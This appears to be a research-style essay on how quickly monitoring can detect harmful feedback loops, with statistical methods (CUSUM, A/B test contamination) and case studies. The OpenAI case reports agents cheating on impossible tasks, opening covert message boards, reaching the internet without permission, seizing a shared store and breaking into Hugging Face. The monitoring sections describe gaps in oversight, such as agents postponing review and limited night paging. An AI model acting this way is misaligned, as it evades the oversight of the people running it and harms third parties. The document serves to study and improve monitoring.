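Adding 0.1 to a risk score is simple but has no obvious equivalent for a paragraph. Changing one word may have no effect or may reverse the meaning. Language model output is also usually partly random, so two runs can diverge without any interference.

Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, had GPT-4o mini, a small older OpenAI model, repeatedly continue its own text for 30 steps. In the main setting, two runs with the same prompt and no disturbance ended in different groups of similar texts about 35% of the time. If an operator changes a sentence and 40% of runs end differently, the change accounts for at most 5 percentage points. Confirming that effect would take nearly 1,500 pairs of runs with the change and as many without it.

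Cutting the loop is often easier than disturbing it. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) studies language models that keep learning while in use by updating some of their weights on the text they process. When such a model learns from its own writing, each update affects the text it will learn from next. To cut this loop, the researchers had a copy of the model read its own writing but discard the updates, and they tested both versions on passages written by people.

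After about 131,000 tokens, the smallest model that kept its updates had a loss 3.01 nats per token higher than its copy's, so it gave each correct token a probability about 20 times lower on average. The extra loss was 6.00 nats per token for a medium-sized model and 0.40 for the largest.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the damage came from the feedback loop or simply from training on model-written text. They had a frozen copy of the model write the text while a separate model learned from it. The learner still trained on machine-written text, but could not influence the text it would see next. This removed over 98% of the damage in both the small and the medium-sized model, so the loop was the main cause.

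A monitor that tracked weight drift would have been misleading. In the small model, the weights moved further from their starting point with the frozen writer than in the full loop, yet the damage with the frozen writer was tiny. They moved furthest when the model learned from human writing, and its predictions improved. A short test would also have missed the problem, because the model that kept its updates and the one that discarded them differed little for roughly the first 16,000 tokens.

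These laboratory comparisons used fairly small models, with copies that could start from identical states. Some operators could run similar comparisons. For example, the retailer whose agents share a notes file could give randomly chosen sessions a frozen copy of the original notes and compare their refusal rate with that of other sessions. If the rates were 10% and 15%, about 680 sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Cutting a loop is harder when other software depends on the output. Wager and colleagues chose to add noise partly because it may be unclear how the rest of a large system should behave with the predictor switched off.

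### When the control group is part of the loop

An A/B test controls for seasons and news, which affect both groups equally, but it can miss a feedback loop that also affects both groups. Jeunen (2023), in *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models*, points out that the models in such tests typically learn from pooled data. Each model therefore trains partly on the consequences of the other's decisions.

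Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by how likely people are to finish them and how long they are likely to watch. A new formula puts more weight on watch time, so it recommends more long videos. Records of those videos go into the shared training data, which changes the predictions for both groups in the A/B test.

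Suppose the new formula raises the share of long videos by 4 percentage points at once, and by another 6 after the models have trained entirely on the data it produces. If users are split evenly and the models train on pooled data, both groups get half of that second effect. The share rises by 7 points in the treatment group and 3 in the control group. The test would show a difference of 4 points, but a full launch would produce an increase of 10. The loop's effect cancels out because it is the same in both groups, so running the test on more users would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

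*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) looked for this contamination in a live test at the advertising company Dable. Clicks cost 19.58 each in local currency with a reference model trained only on data from its own decisions, and 9.73 with a version trained on pooled data. The aim was to predict how the uncontaminated model would behave, so the lower cost doesn't mean pooled training worked better. The test covered one advertiser for three days, and the wide margins of error overlap (13.33 to 32.16 and 5.95 to 20.08). The evidence is much clearer in the simulations, where pooled training changed the model's choices about eight times as much as training on its own half of the data did, by a standard measure of the difference between probabilities.

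Splitting the data leaves less to train each model on. Oh and colleagues propose a compromise that drops a record from the other model if the new model would have picked a very different ad or bid much less. In their simulations, the best filters kept about a fifth of the other model's records and beat both pooling and splitting. Si keeps all the records but reweights them. If a record has a 75% chance of coming from the treatment group in an even split, it counts 1.5 times in training the treatment model and 0.5 times in training the control model. This works if the estimated chances are accurate, though Si tested it only in simulations.

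Another option is to randomise whole groups, such as countries, and train a separate model for each side. A loop within one country then has little effect on the others. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) finds both benefits and drawbacks in this design and in two that split the data. The main drawback of grouping is the small number of groups. People in the same country resemble one another, so if just 1% of the variation in behaviour lies between countries, a million users split equally among 20 countries provide only about as much information as 2,000 independent users.

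A platform can also switch all its users back and forth between two versions at randomly chosen times. One version then doesn't distort the results of the other, provided that its effects have faded before measurement of the other begins. With a gain of 0.9 per day, an effect takes 22 days to fall to a tenth of its size. If the platform switches every four weeks and ignores the first 22 days after each switch, it gets 13 usable periods of six days a year. With a gain of 1 or more, the effect never fades, so the platform would have to restore the old model and data before each switch, and it still could not restore its users' habits.

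### The cost of disturbing live decisions

All these experiments change the decisions some people receive. That hardly matters for a search engine, but at a lender it is easy to underestimate how many people they affect. Suppose applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds and the cut-off is at the average. Adding noise of 0.1 to 78,400 scores would change about 1,250 decisions, and about half of those applicants would be refused a loan they would otherwise have got.

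The applicants whose decisions change would all be borderline cases, where the original decision was almost as likely to have gone the other way. More noise would change fewer decisions in total because the lender would need fewer applicants. With noise of 0.25, it would need only 12,544 applicants and change about 500 decisions, though some of those applicants would be further from the borderline.

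The checkerboard is much harder to justify because it ignores the merits of each case. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that it deliberately misclassifies some cases, and that another method is needed where this is unethical. A bank would have to let through transactions it believed were fraudulent, and a hospital might have to give palliative care to a patient it could cure. Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that when an effect is subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to use a model at all unless another method can detect the effect. That seems too strict for low-stakes uses, but it is a fair warning for medicine. If a harmful loop is already running, not testing for it also harms people, and they are harder to count.

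The noise has to be random, but it does not have to lower anyone's score. A lender could add either 0 or 0.2 to each score with equal probability, which gives the same standard deviation of 0.1. About 1,560 more applicants would get loans, and nobody would lose one because of the test. The lender would bear most of the cost through extra defaults, although borrowers who could not repay would also be harmed.

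## How detection delay compares with the speed of a loop

A lender that adds noise to its scores can wait for all the results and analyse them once. Monitoring software has to assess after every new reading whether the evidence so far justifies an alert. Acting on weak evidence often causes false alarms, but waiting for strong evidence delays the alert while a harmful loop keeps growing.

### Adding up small pieces of evidence

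The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Take the retailer whose refund agents share a notes file, and suppose they normally refuse 10% of requests. To find out quickly if that rises to 15%, the retailer's software keeps a running score:

1. Start the score at zero.
2. After each request, add the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is at a 15% refusal rate than at 10%. A refusal is 1.5 times as likely, so it adds 0.41. A granted refund is slightly less likely (85% against 90%), so it takes off 0.06.
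3. If the score drops below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the score reaches a threshold, h.

At the normal refusal rate, the many small deductions outweigh the few additions, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At a 15% refusal rate, it rises by about 0.012 per request on average. Without the reset to zero, a year at the normal rate would leave the score far below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back before a new problem could trigger the alarm.

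Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the theory behind two useful approximations:

average time between false alarms ≥ e^h readings

average delay ≈ h ÷ D

Here D, the information per reading, is the average amount that one reading adds to the score after the change. For at most one false alarm per million requests, h is about 13.8, and the retailer would detect the rise after roughly 1,130 requests. At 500 requests a day, that takes a little over two days, during which the agents wrongly refuse about 57 customers. Raising h by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds only 82 requests to the delay.

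In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden showed that, as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest achievable by any procedure that meets the same limit on false alarms. He measured delay as the average in the worst case, over all possible times for the change and all possible earlier readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls his finding the first optimality result for the problem. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate, as *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts.

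These proofs assume independent readings and known probability distributions before and after the change, which real systems rarely provide. Still, they suggest that cleverer statistics on the same readings can gain very little over a well-tuned CUSUM. A large improvement has to come from better data, so a buyer can ask a vendor who offers a faster alarm what new data it uses.

### Faint, numerous and growing signals

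Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with readings whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after the 500th, a shift too small to see in a plot of the raw data. With a threshold of 2, the alarm sounded 60 readings after the change, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at the 112th reading.

That run was lucky, and its threshold was loose enough to produce a false alarm about every 1,000 readings. The information per reading is 0.1² ÷ 2 = 0.005, so a threshold that allows one false alarm per million readings gives a delay of about 2,800 readings. That is 46 minutes if readings arrive every second, nearly two days if they arrive every minute, and seven and a half years if they arrive every day.

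The e^h rule sets the threshold higher than necessary for shifts this small, because the true gap between false alarms is much longer than the minimum it guarantees. An operator who set the threshold by simulation could cut the delay to about 1,500 readings. But both delays are averages, and *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that the average may be the wrong thing to minimize if an alarm is useless after a deadline. With the e^h threshold, the alarm would meet a deadline of 2,000 readings only about 30% of the time.

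A large AI system produces thousands of streams of readings, perhaps one for each tool or customer. If an operator watches 10,000 streams and keeps the old threshold, false alarms could come as often as every 100 readings, or about 14 times a day if each stream produces one reading a minute. To restore the rate of one false alarm per million readings for the whole system, each stream can average only one per ten billion. That raises the threshold h to about 23 and the delay to about 4,600 readings.

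So monitoring 10,000 times as many streams makes the delay two thirds longer. Halving the size of the shift on a single stream would quadruple the delay, to about 11,000 readings. Faint signals are therefore a bigger problem for an operator than scale. Scale can even help if one loop moves every stream at once, because the average of 10,000 independent streams has a hundredth of the noise of a single stream. If every stream shifted by 0.1 standard deviations, the average would show it at the first reading.

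A loop with a gain above 1 produces a shift that starts small and grows, unlike the constant shift assumed so far. Suppose the shift begins at 0.01 standard deviations and grows by 10% with each reading. The information in a reading depends on the square of the shift, so the early readings contribute almost nothing to detection. A CUSUM designed for this pattern of growth raises an alarm after about 57 readings, when the shift has grown about 220-fold and exceeds two standard deviations.

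| Signal | Readings to detect, one stream | Readings to detect, 10,000 streams |
|---|---|---|
| Steady shift of 1 standard deviation | 28 | 46 |
| Steady shift of 0.1 | 2,800 | 4,600 |
| Steady shift of 0.01 | 280,000 | 460,000 |
| Shift of 0.01, growing 10% per reading | 57 | 60 |

A disturbance that starts ten times smaller takes about 24 readings longer to detect, but it has grown to about the same size by then. For a given growth rate, the noise in the readings largely determines how big a problem is when it is detected.

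Growth also narrows the advantage of CUSUM over much cruder alarms, such as a Shewhart chart, which compares only the latest reading with a limit. To detect the steady shift of 0.1, a Shewhart chart would need about 600,000 readings, compared with 2,800 for CUSUM. For the growing shift, CUSUM needs about 57 readings and the Shewhart chart about 64, by which time the shift has grown about 400-fold. A CUSUM tuned to a steady shift of 0.1 is slower than either on the growing shift, taking about 76 readings, by which time the shift has grown nearly 1,300-fold.

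This partly supports using a price ceiling, which neither Amazon seller had. An operator can also run both kinds of alarm, each with half of the false-alarm allowance, which lengthens the 2,800-reading delay by only about 140 readings.

Feedback can also lengthen the delay by making successive readings resemble each other. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes lower limits on the delay for readings that are not independent, along with procedures that approach those limits. If a stabilising loop has a gain of 0.9 and completes one lap per reading while random disturbances keep arriving, successive readings have a correlation of 0.9. Each reading then carries a nineteenth as much information about a steady shift as an independent reading with the same spread. The delay of 2,800 readings becomes about 52,000, so even a harmless loop can greatly delay detection of an unrelated fault.

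### From the first harm to the stop

The statistics account for only part of the time between the start of a harmful change and the moment someone stops it. The operator's software has to record what happened. Someone may have to wait for ground-truth labels. The evidence then has to build up to the threshold, a person or another program has to decide whether the alarm is real, and the stop order has to take effect. While all this goes on, the loop multiplies the harm by

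2^(total lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the harm from a feedback loop doubles every hour. If recording takes 5 minutes, the statistical analysis two hours, the decision one hour and the shutdown 10 minutes, the harm grows about 9.5-fold before the loop stops. Cutting an hour from the total delay would halve the final harm, whichever stage it came from, so the operator should start with the hour that is easiest to cut. That will often be time an alert spends waiting in a queue.

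The statistical stage gets shorter as the loop speeds up, because the number of doublings it takes changes little. From a starting shift of 0.01 standard deviations, a loop that grows 10% per reading takes about eight doublings to trigger a well-matched alarm, and one that doubles with every reading takes about ten. The other stages take the same time however fast the loop grows. During a fifteen-minute decision, a loop that doubles hourly goes through a quarter of a doubling, and one that doubles every minute goes through fifteen. Even the best alarm therefore makes little difference for a very fast loop if a person still has to respond to it.

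Waiting for labels can delay detection far longer than anything else. A hospital, for example, needs 30 days to learn whether a patient came back within 30 days. If a loop runs through retraining on those labels, the wait slows the loop as well as the alarm, because the loop cannot grow until the labels arrive. Slow labels are dangerous when the loop doesn't depend on them and runs fast, as when a video service updates its recommendations every hour from clicks but judges them by how many subscribers leave at the end of the year.

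Checking more often has a limited benefit. If the retailer counts refusals every minute instead of every hour, each count is noisier and the total evidence is the same, so it saves only the wait for the hour to end. Rao and colleagues list the best timing for monitoring as an open question. There is probably no general answer, but the formula gives a minimum standard for any particular loop. To keep harm from more than doubling before it stops, the total lag must be no longer than one doubling time.

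### Half an hour at OpenAI

AI companies now publish some of their detection delays, mainly for agents that write code inside the company. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*, OpenAI used an evaluator model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. Anthropic also reviewed sessions after they ended.

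*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies safety methods from industries such as aviation to a typical AI company. The researchers, from Oxford, the risk-management group SaferAI and elsewhere, pieced together their picture of the company from public documents. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is adequate given how fast agents act. An agent's code can pass review and join the company's main codebase before the monitor has scored the session that produced it, so the score can come too late to keep the code out.

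One hazard on their list is a stop order that arrives after the agent has done the damage. This can happen even when nothing is broken. The warning may have waited in a queue, or staff may have recognised the problem at once but spent too long on the approval procedure. Because they worked from public documents, they could show that such failures are possible, but not how often these occur.

Whether half an hour is too long depends on the loop. The next table shows the factor by which harm grows during each lag. The longest lag runs from 6 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. the following Monday.

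| Doubling time | 35 seconds | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 63 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 | 1 billion | Hits some limit first | Hits some limit first |
| 10 minutes | 1.04 | 8 | 512 | Hits some limit first |
| 1 hour | 1.01 | 1.4 | 2.8 | Hits some limit first |
| 1 day | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.04 | 6.2 |
| 2.9 days (the Amazon book price) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.9 |

A half-hour detection delay hardly matters for some loops in software development. Carlucci and colleagues describe one in which an agent writes code, tests and documentation, the company adds them to its codebase, and the agent reads that codebase before its next task. Over months, the agent's habits become part of the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes. Reviewing each session within one minute instead of 30 would not help. The company would have to compare the codebase with an older standard that the agent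 had not influenced.

OpenAI has since changed its system, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026). For its most advanced training runs and for internal use of its coding agent, Codex, an evaluator model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The most urgent security alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones pause the work automatically.

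The fixed interval matters because agents could previously postpone their review indefinitely. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research tested the version of the system in use until 21 July and found that the monitor started only when an agent handed control back to the user. If an agent kept working, the half-hour delay would never have begun, and a published average would not have shown this.

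The newer figures give a rough total delay for an agent that goes wrong just after a check. Once OpenAI has made its planned change, the next check will come within 30 minutes, and staff will usually get the alert within another 15. In a September case, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after the system flagged it. OpenAI's "Control Room" stops further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. These steps add up to about 49 minutes, plus the time the person takes to decide. The shutdown takes about 1% of the 49 minutes, so speeding it up would barely reduce the delay.

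Targets from August allow a longer total delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show that the alert was false within another 30 minutes. Adding the wait of up to 30 minutes for the check itself brings the total to about an hour and a half.

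But these totals assume that somebody is on call. Diario TI reports that OpenAI does not page staff round the clock for every alert because of false alarms. Only alerts from the most advanced training can page someone at night. Most other traffic triggers pages only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic. The original half-hour figure applied to internal coding, so a response there may take days even if the review is prompt.

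False alarms and delay are linked as they are in CUSUM, except that here staff have in effect adjusted the threshold by ignoring phone alerts. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would cap the longest stage but cause some needless interruptions, a tradeoff that seems well worth making for any loop that could double overnight.

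For other workloads, small classifiers first screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of what the classifiers clear, in case they have missed something. If they miss a new kind of fault entirely, it has to occur about 14 times before the sample has an even chance of including a case. A fault that starts with a single case and keeps doubling reaches that total after about three doublings, and the reviewer still has to recognise it.

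Automated investigators can shorten the decision stage. OpenAI uses Codex agents to investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT, and in just over three months they found the root cause in over 600 of more than 1,700 investigations. An engineer still reviews each proposed fix. But a slowdown is easy to confirm and has an obvious measure of success. An investigator looking at the refund loop would first have to work out that the refusals were wrong.

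OpenAI's monitors mostly look for an individual agent that deceives someone or exceeds its permissions. The half-hour delay applies to the kind of fault they were built to recognise. The company also compares reports across cases to find recurring patterns, but a loop made of sessions that look normal may produce no reports to compare.

An operator can remove the detection delay for a given action by making the agent wait for the check. A one-minute wait before deleting a database is a minor delay, but the same wait before each of several thousand file reads would slow the agent severely. OpenAI runs its reviews in parallel with the work, partly so that training need not stop for every investigation. Its monitoring for customers' agents also runs in parallel and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions as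 well, because the monitor can miss problems.

### Signs that come before the growth

All of these alarms go off only once harm is under way. Ecologists have looked for warnings that appear while a lake or fishery still seems healthy. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. They called this critical slowing down.

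A feedback loop also recovers more slowly from disturbances as its gain rises towards 1. A disturbance halves in one lap at a gain of 0.5, in 6.6 laps at 0.9 and in 69 laps at 0.99. At higher gains, new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded, so the readings swing more widely and each one looks more like the last. The formula that Gao and colleagues gave for errors carried over between retrainings gives a spread 1.15 times that of the incoming noise at a gain of 0.5 and 7.1 times at 0.99. The correlation between readings one lap apart equals the gain. An operator could in principle see the spread and the correlation rise, and intervene before disturbances start to grow.

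In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out that researchers had often tested warning signals on historical records of systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, without first becoming less stable, and found that common warning signals produced an elevated rate of false positives. A system that tips by chance has usually just drifted a long way in one direction, which looks a lot like slow recovery.

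*Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* compared how often early warning signals miss a real transition with how often they give a false alarm. It found that error rates could be very high even under favourable assumptions. Fitting a model of the system worked better than tracking the spread or the correlation alone, and the paper did not reject early warnings altogether.

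The amount of data needed is a serious obstacle for AI systems too. An operator who uses the correlation between readings to tell a gain of 0.8 from one of 0.9 needs about 430 laps at each level for an 80% chance of success. Those laps take about seven minutes if the loop closes every second, but 14 months if it closes once a day, and the gain would have to stay constant throughout.

A loop's gain often changes. If an operator lets eight agents instead of four read each agent's work, the gain of a cheat spreading among them can jump from 0.8 to 1.6 in one step, with no gradual approach to observe. Correlation can also be high without a loop, as in the search engine whose news pages simply keep carrying news.

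Unlike people who study lakes, AI operators can often run many copies of the same system. Boettiger and Hastings noted that experiments with replicates avoid the selection problem entirely. An operator could run twenty copies of an agent team, add readers to the shared file in half of them, and check whether the warning signs appear before the cheating spreads. But an operator who can do that can also count how often agents copy what they read and calculate the gain directly, which takes less data than waiting for the variance to rise.

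## What late detection has cost in practice

In 2010, a loop between trading programs crashed the US stock market within minutes. In 2026, an accounting agent ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour, and AI agents at OpenAI left messages for one another for ten weeks before the company understood what the messages had led to. For each incident, we need to establish when the loop started, when a sign of it was first recorded, when a person recognised it and when it stopped.

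### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. Prices had already fallen that day because investors feared a European government default, and buyers were scarce. The sale started at 2:32 p.m., according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

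According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the same firm had made a similarly large trade within the previous year, but had spread it over five hours and had people place some of the orders. This time the sale took about 20 minutes.

The loop ran through trading volume, because the fund's program sold faster when volume rose. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon resold them, often to one another, and every resale added to the volume. If each contract the fund sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, its program would then sell another 9% of that volume, so the loop gain is 0.09m. If every contract had gone to a buyer who kept it, m would have been 1 and the effect would have died out almost at once. The gain passes 1 when each sale leads to more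 than about 11 trades. The regulators' figures do not include m, but they show a great deal of resale. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings.

E-mini prices fell about 3% in the three minutes from 2:41, then another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, roughly seven times as fast. Based on those two readings alone, the speed of the fall doubled about once a minute. Buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

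At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise move the price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent at the time. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could occur, and an auction set the price at which trading restarted. Prices steadied and then rose. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on anyone finding and stopping it.

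Individual shares fared worse. Many trading firms' own automatic limits shut down their systems. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Out of caution, some firms cut back their buying and others stopped, which together removed many of the remaining buyers. Companies that give every AI agent its own emergency stop could cause the same problem if other systems depend on those agents.

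Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were executed at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades but not those with smaller price moves, so an investor who had sold at half price had to bear the loss. The circuit breakers that would have halted the whole market never triggered.

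The regulators published preliminary findings on 18 May and their full findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The full findings came 147 days after a crash that had lasted less than half an hour. The regulators had plenty of data. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reports that the preliminary work covered trades in over 19 billion shares and the best quotes on each exchange for over 7,800 securities at every millisecond of the day.

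Watching the fastest traders more closely would not necessarily have helped. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between these traders' holdings and prices did not change as the market fell, although it did for slower market makers. An alarm for unusual behaviour by high-frequency traders might therefore not have gone off. The study is not fully independent of the official account, because regulators based part of that account on an early version of it.

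Researchers kept arguing about the fund's role. The data company Nanex said the fund had never sent orders priced to trade immediately, while a study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which trade at the best price available. The exchange's records were good enough, but nobody could identify the cause of the fall in time. The five-second pause worked because it did not depend on knowing the cause.

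### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent entered a runaway loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in less than an hour. It generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. A spending limit could have capped the charges.

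*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives a more detailed but second-hand account. The agent was reconciling a ledger at a global financial-services firm when it reached a corrupted null value, an entry that normally marks missing data. A formatting tool failed on the entry, and the agent kept trying to correct it. Each failure became the input to another attempt, creating a feedback loop.

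At a steady pace, the agent would have made about four calls a second at $3.33 each, or over $800 a minute. A $1,000 cap would have stopped it in a little over a minute. But many calls probably ran at once, because an agent that waits for each answer before trying again would struggle to make four such costly calls a second. The number running at once may have grown, in which case the pace was not steady.

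An early alarm saves more money when spending accelerates. If the agent spent at a constant rate for an hour, stopping it after 30 minutes would have saved $25,000. If its rate of spending doubled every ten minutes, stopping it at the same point would have saved about $44,000, because most of the spending would have come near the end. The published accounts give no times for the first alert or the shutdown, so neither the savings from an earlier alarm nor the detection delay is known.

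The cloud provider must have counted the calls, since it charged for them, but nothing used that count to stop the agent. Churchill argues that the firm needed a limit checked before every paid call, and that a dashboard or spending alert would have come too late. That is right about a weekly cost report but too pessimistic about alerts. If the agent made calls at a steady pace, an alert on the call rate that stopped it after two minutes would have left over 95% of the money unspent. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (March 2026) already advised companies to set alerts for sudden changes in token use, mainly as possible signs of an attack.

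A cap would have protected the budget better than the transactions. The agent could write directly to the firm's billing databases, so even its first 200 calls, costing under $700, might have disrupted live business. Churchill's other suggestion, to let the agent propose corrections but require a person or a second check to apply them, would protect the transactions better. Somebody would then have to review routine corrections too.

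### Ten weeks at OpenAI

The OpenAI incident took place in training and internal testing, not in a customer product. Many of the test runs shared a store of software packages, and agents started leaving notes for one another there. Some agents later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

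| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known file to the store | Nothing yet |
| 12–13 May | Left a note asking for a missing file; other agents found such notes and added their own | Nothing yet |
| About 26 May | Used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both |
| 27 June | Searched the internal network, which set off a security alert | Responders traced it to a test whose agents were using the board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
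| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, took it offline and rebuilt it |
| 8 July | Started a new message board | Staff had restarted the tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI made the connection |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a security incident; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
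| 19 July | Set off another security alert at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident and disabled 311 areas of the store used for messages |

The notes formed a loop because agents that read them went on to write more. They also built on what they found, sharing tools and credentials and agreeing on a message format. OpenAI has not published the number of notes by date, so the doubling time is unknown.

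Most of the traffic on the board came from tasks that may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity evaluation. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Vaid's agents also cheated on a problem for which no honest solution could pass. Removing broken tasks would probably have slowed the loop without anyone having to detect it.

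Training also contributed to the incident. OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from earlier training runs and found rare cases in which they had used improvised channels to work together, behaviour that training then reinforced. In one run that contributed to the main model involved, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A dashboard that only counted messages would not have shown this rise.

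The agents that started the second board in July came from a model that had trained while the first board existed. Rebuilding the store removed the old notes but not whatever the model had learned, which would explain why a new board appeared so soon. OpenAI thinks this training likely made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents, but it does not report a comparison run in which agents trained without such a channel, so it is hard to say how much the training contributed.

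Detection worked better than the final date suggests. A team saw the board 46 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's systems, and the security alert on 27 June, 14 days before the break-in, led responders to it. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders of incident detection and response did not know about the board or why the messages mattered. They dealt with a compromised server, closed the security holes they had found and let the tests restart.

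The record was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face's staff could see an intruder but not the tests the intruder came from, and OpenAI had not connected its tests to the intrusion. The companies made the connection only on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials and found that some matched. Reid and colleagues had warned about records being split this way.

By then, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. All the damage to Hugging Face that OpenAI reports from the July break-in came after the June alert. But stopping the one test run that responders were looking at might not have prevented that damage, because many runs shared the store. Someone would have had to recognise the board as a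 problem across all of them.

### Fast and slow loops

| | Flash crash | Accounting agent | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2:32 p.m. | Time not published | 12 May, with the first note |
| First recorded sign | Rising volume and heavy resale, by about 2:41 p.m. | The first repeated calls | The note itself; a team saw the board about 26 May |
| Recognition | Preliminary findings after 12 days, full findings after 147 | Time not published | Responders identified the board on 27 June; OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
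| Containment | 2:45:28 p.m. for futures, about 3 p.m. for most shares | Apparently within the hour | 19–20 July |
| Was it a loop? | Yes, through volume and prices | Yes, but nobody has published whether it grew | Yes, through notes and probably through training |
| Main failure | Attributing the fall in time | Responding automatically | Passing on what one team knew, and acting on it |

The flash crash happened too fast for anyone to intervene, so the exchange had to rely on the 6-point limit and five-second pause it had chosen beforehand. The accounting agent was slower, and someone watching it could have saved most of the money. But watching a routine ledger job for an hour in case it goes wrong is a poor use of someone's time, and a cap can limit the loss at almost no cost.

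For most of the ten weeks, OpenAI needed one person to have both the observations from May, June and July and the authority to stop more than one run, more than it needed speed. Raising an alarm an hour sooner would have made little difference to a team that had seen the board 46 days before the break-in. OpenAI's GPT-4o episode, which took days from release to rollback, falls between these extremes.

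A simple limit might not have caught the message board. Each note was small, and the overall rate of unauthorised communication barely changed in the training run that OpenAI examined. The traffic eventually overloaded the store on 4 July, but an outage is a very late warning, and this one made the problem look to responders like a broken server.

A feedback loop that develops slowly can also end quickly. Once agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to go from an alert to the first shutdowns. A response that fast on 11 July would have shortened the break-in but not prevented it, because the agents had already shared some of Hugging Face's credentials that morning. Earlier, when the board still looked like a curiosity, people had weeks to discuss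 what to do.

### Were the signs clear at the time?

All these accounts come from people who knew how the incident ended. Knowing about the break-in makes a note asking for a missing file look like the start of it, but on 12 May the note was one odd action at a company whose later review covered millions of agent runs. OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

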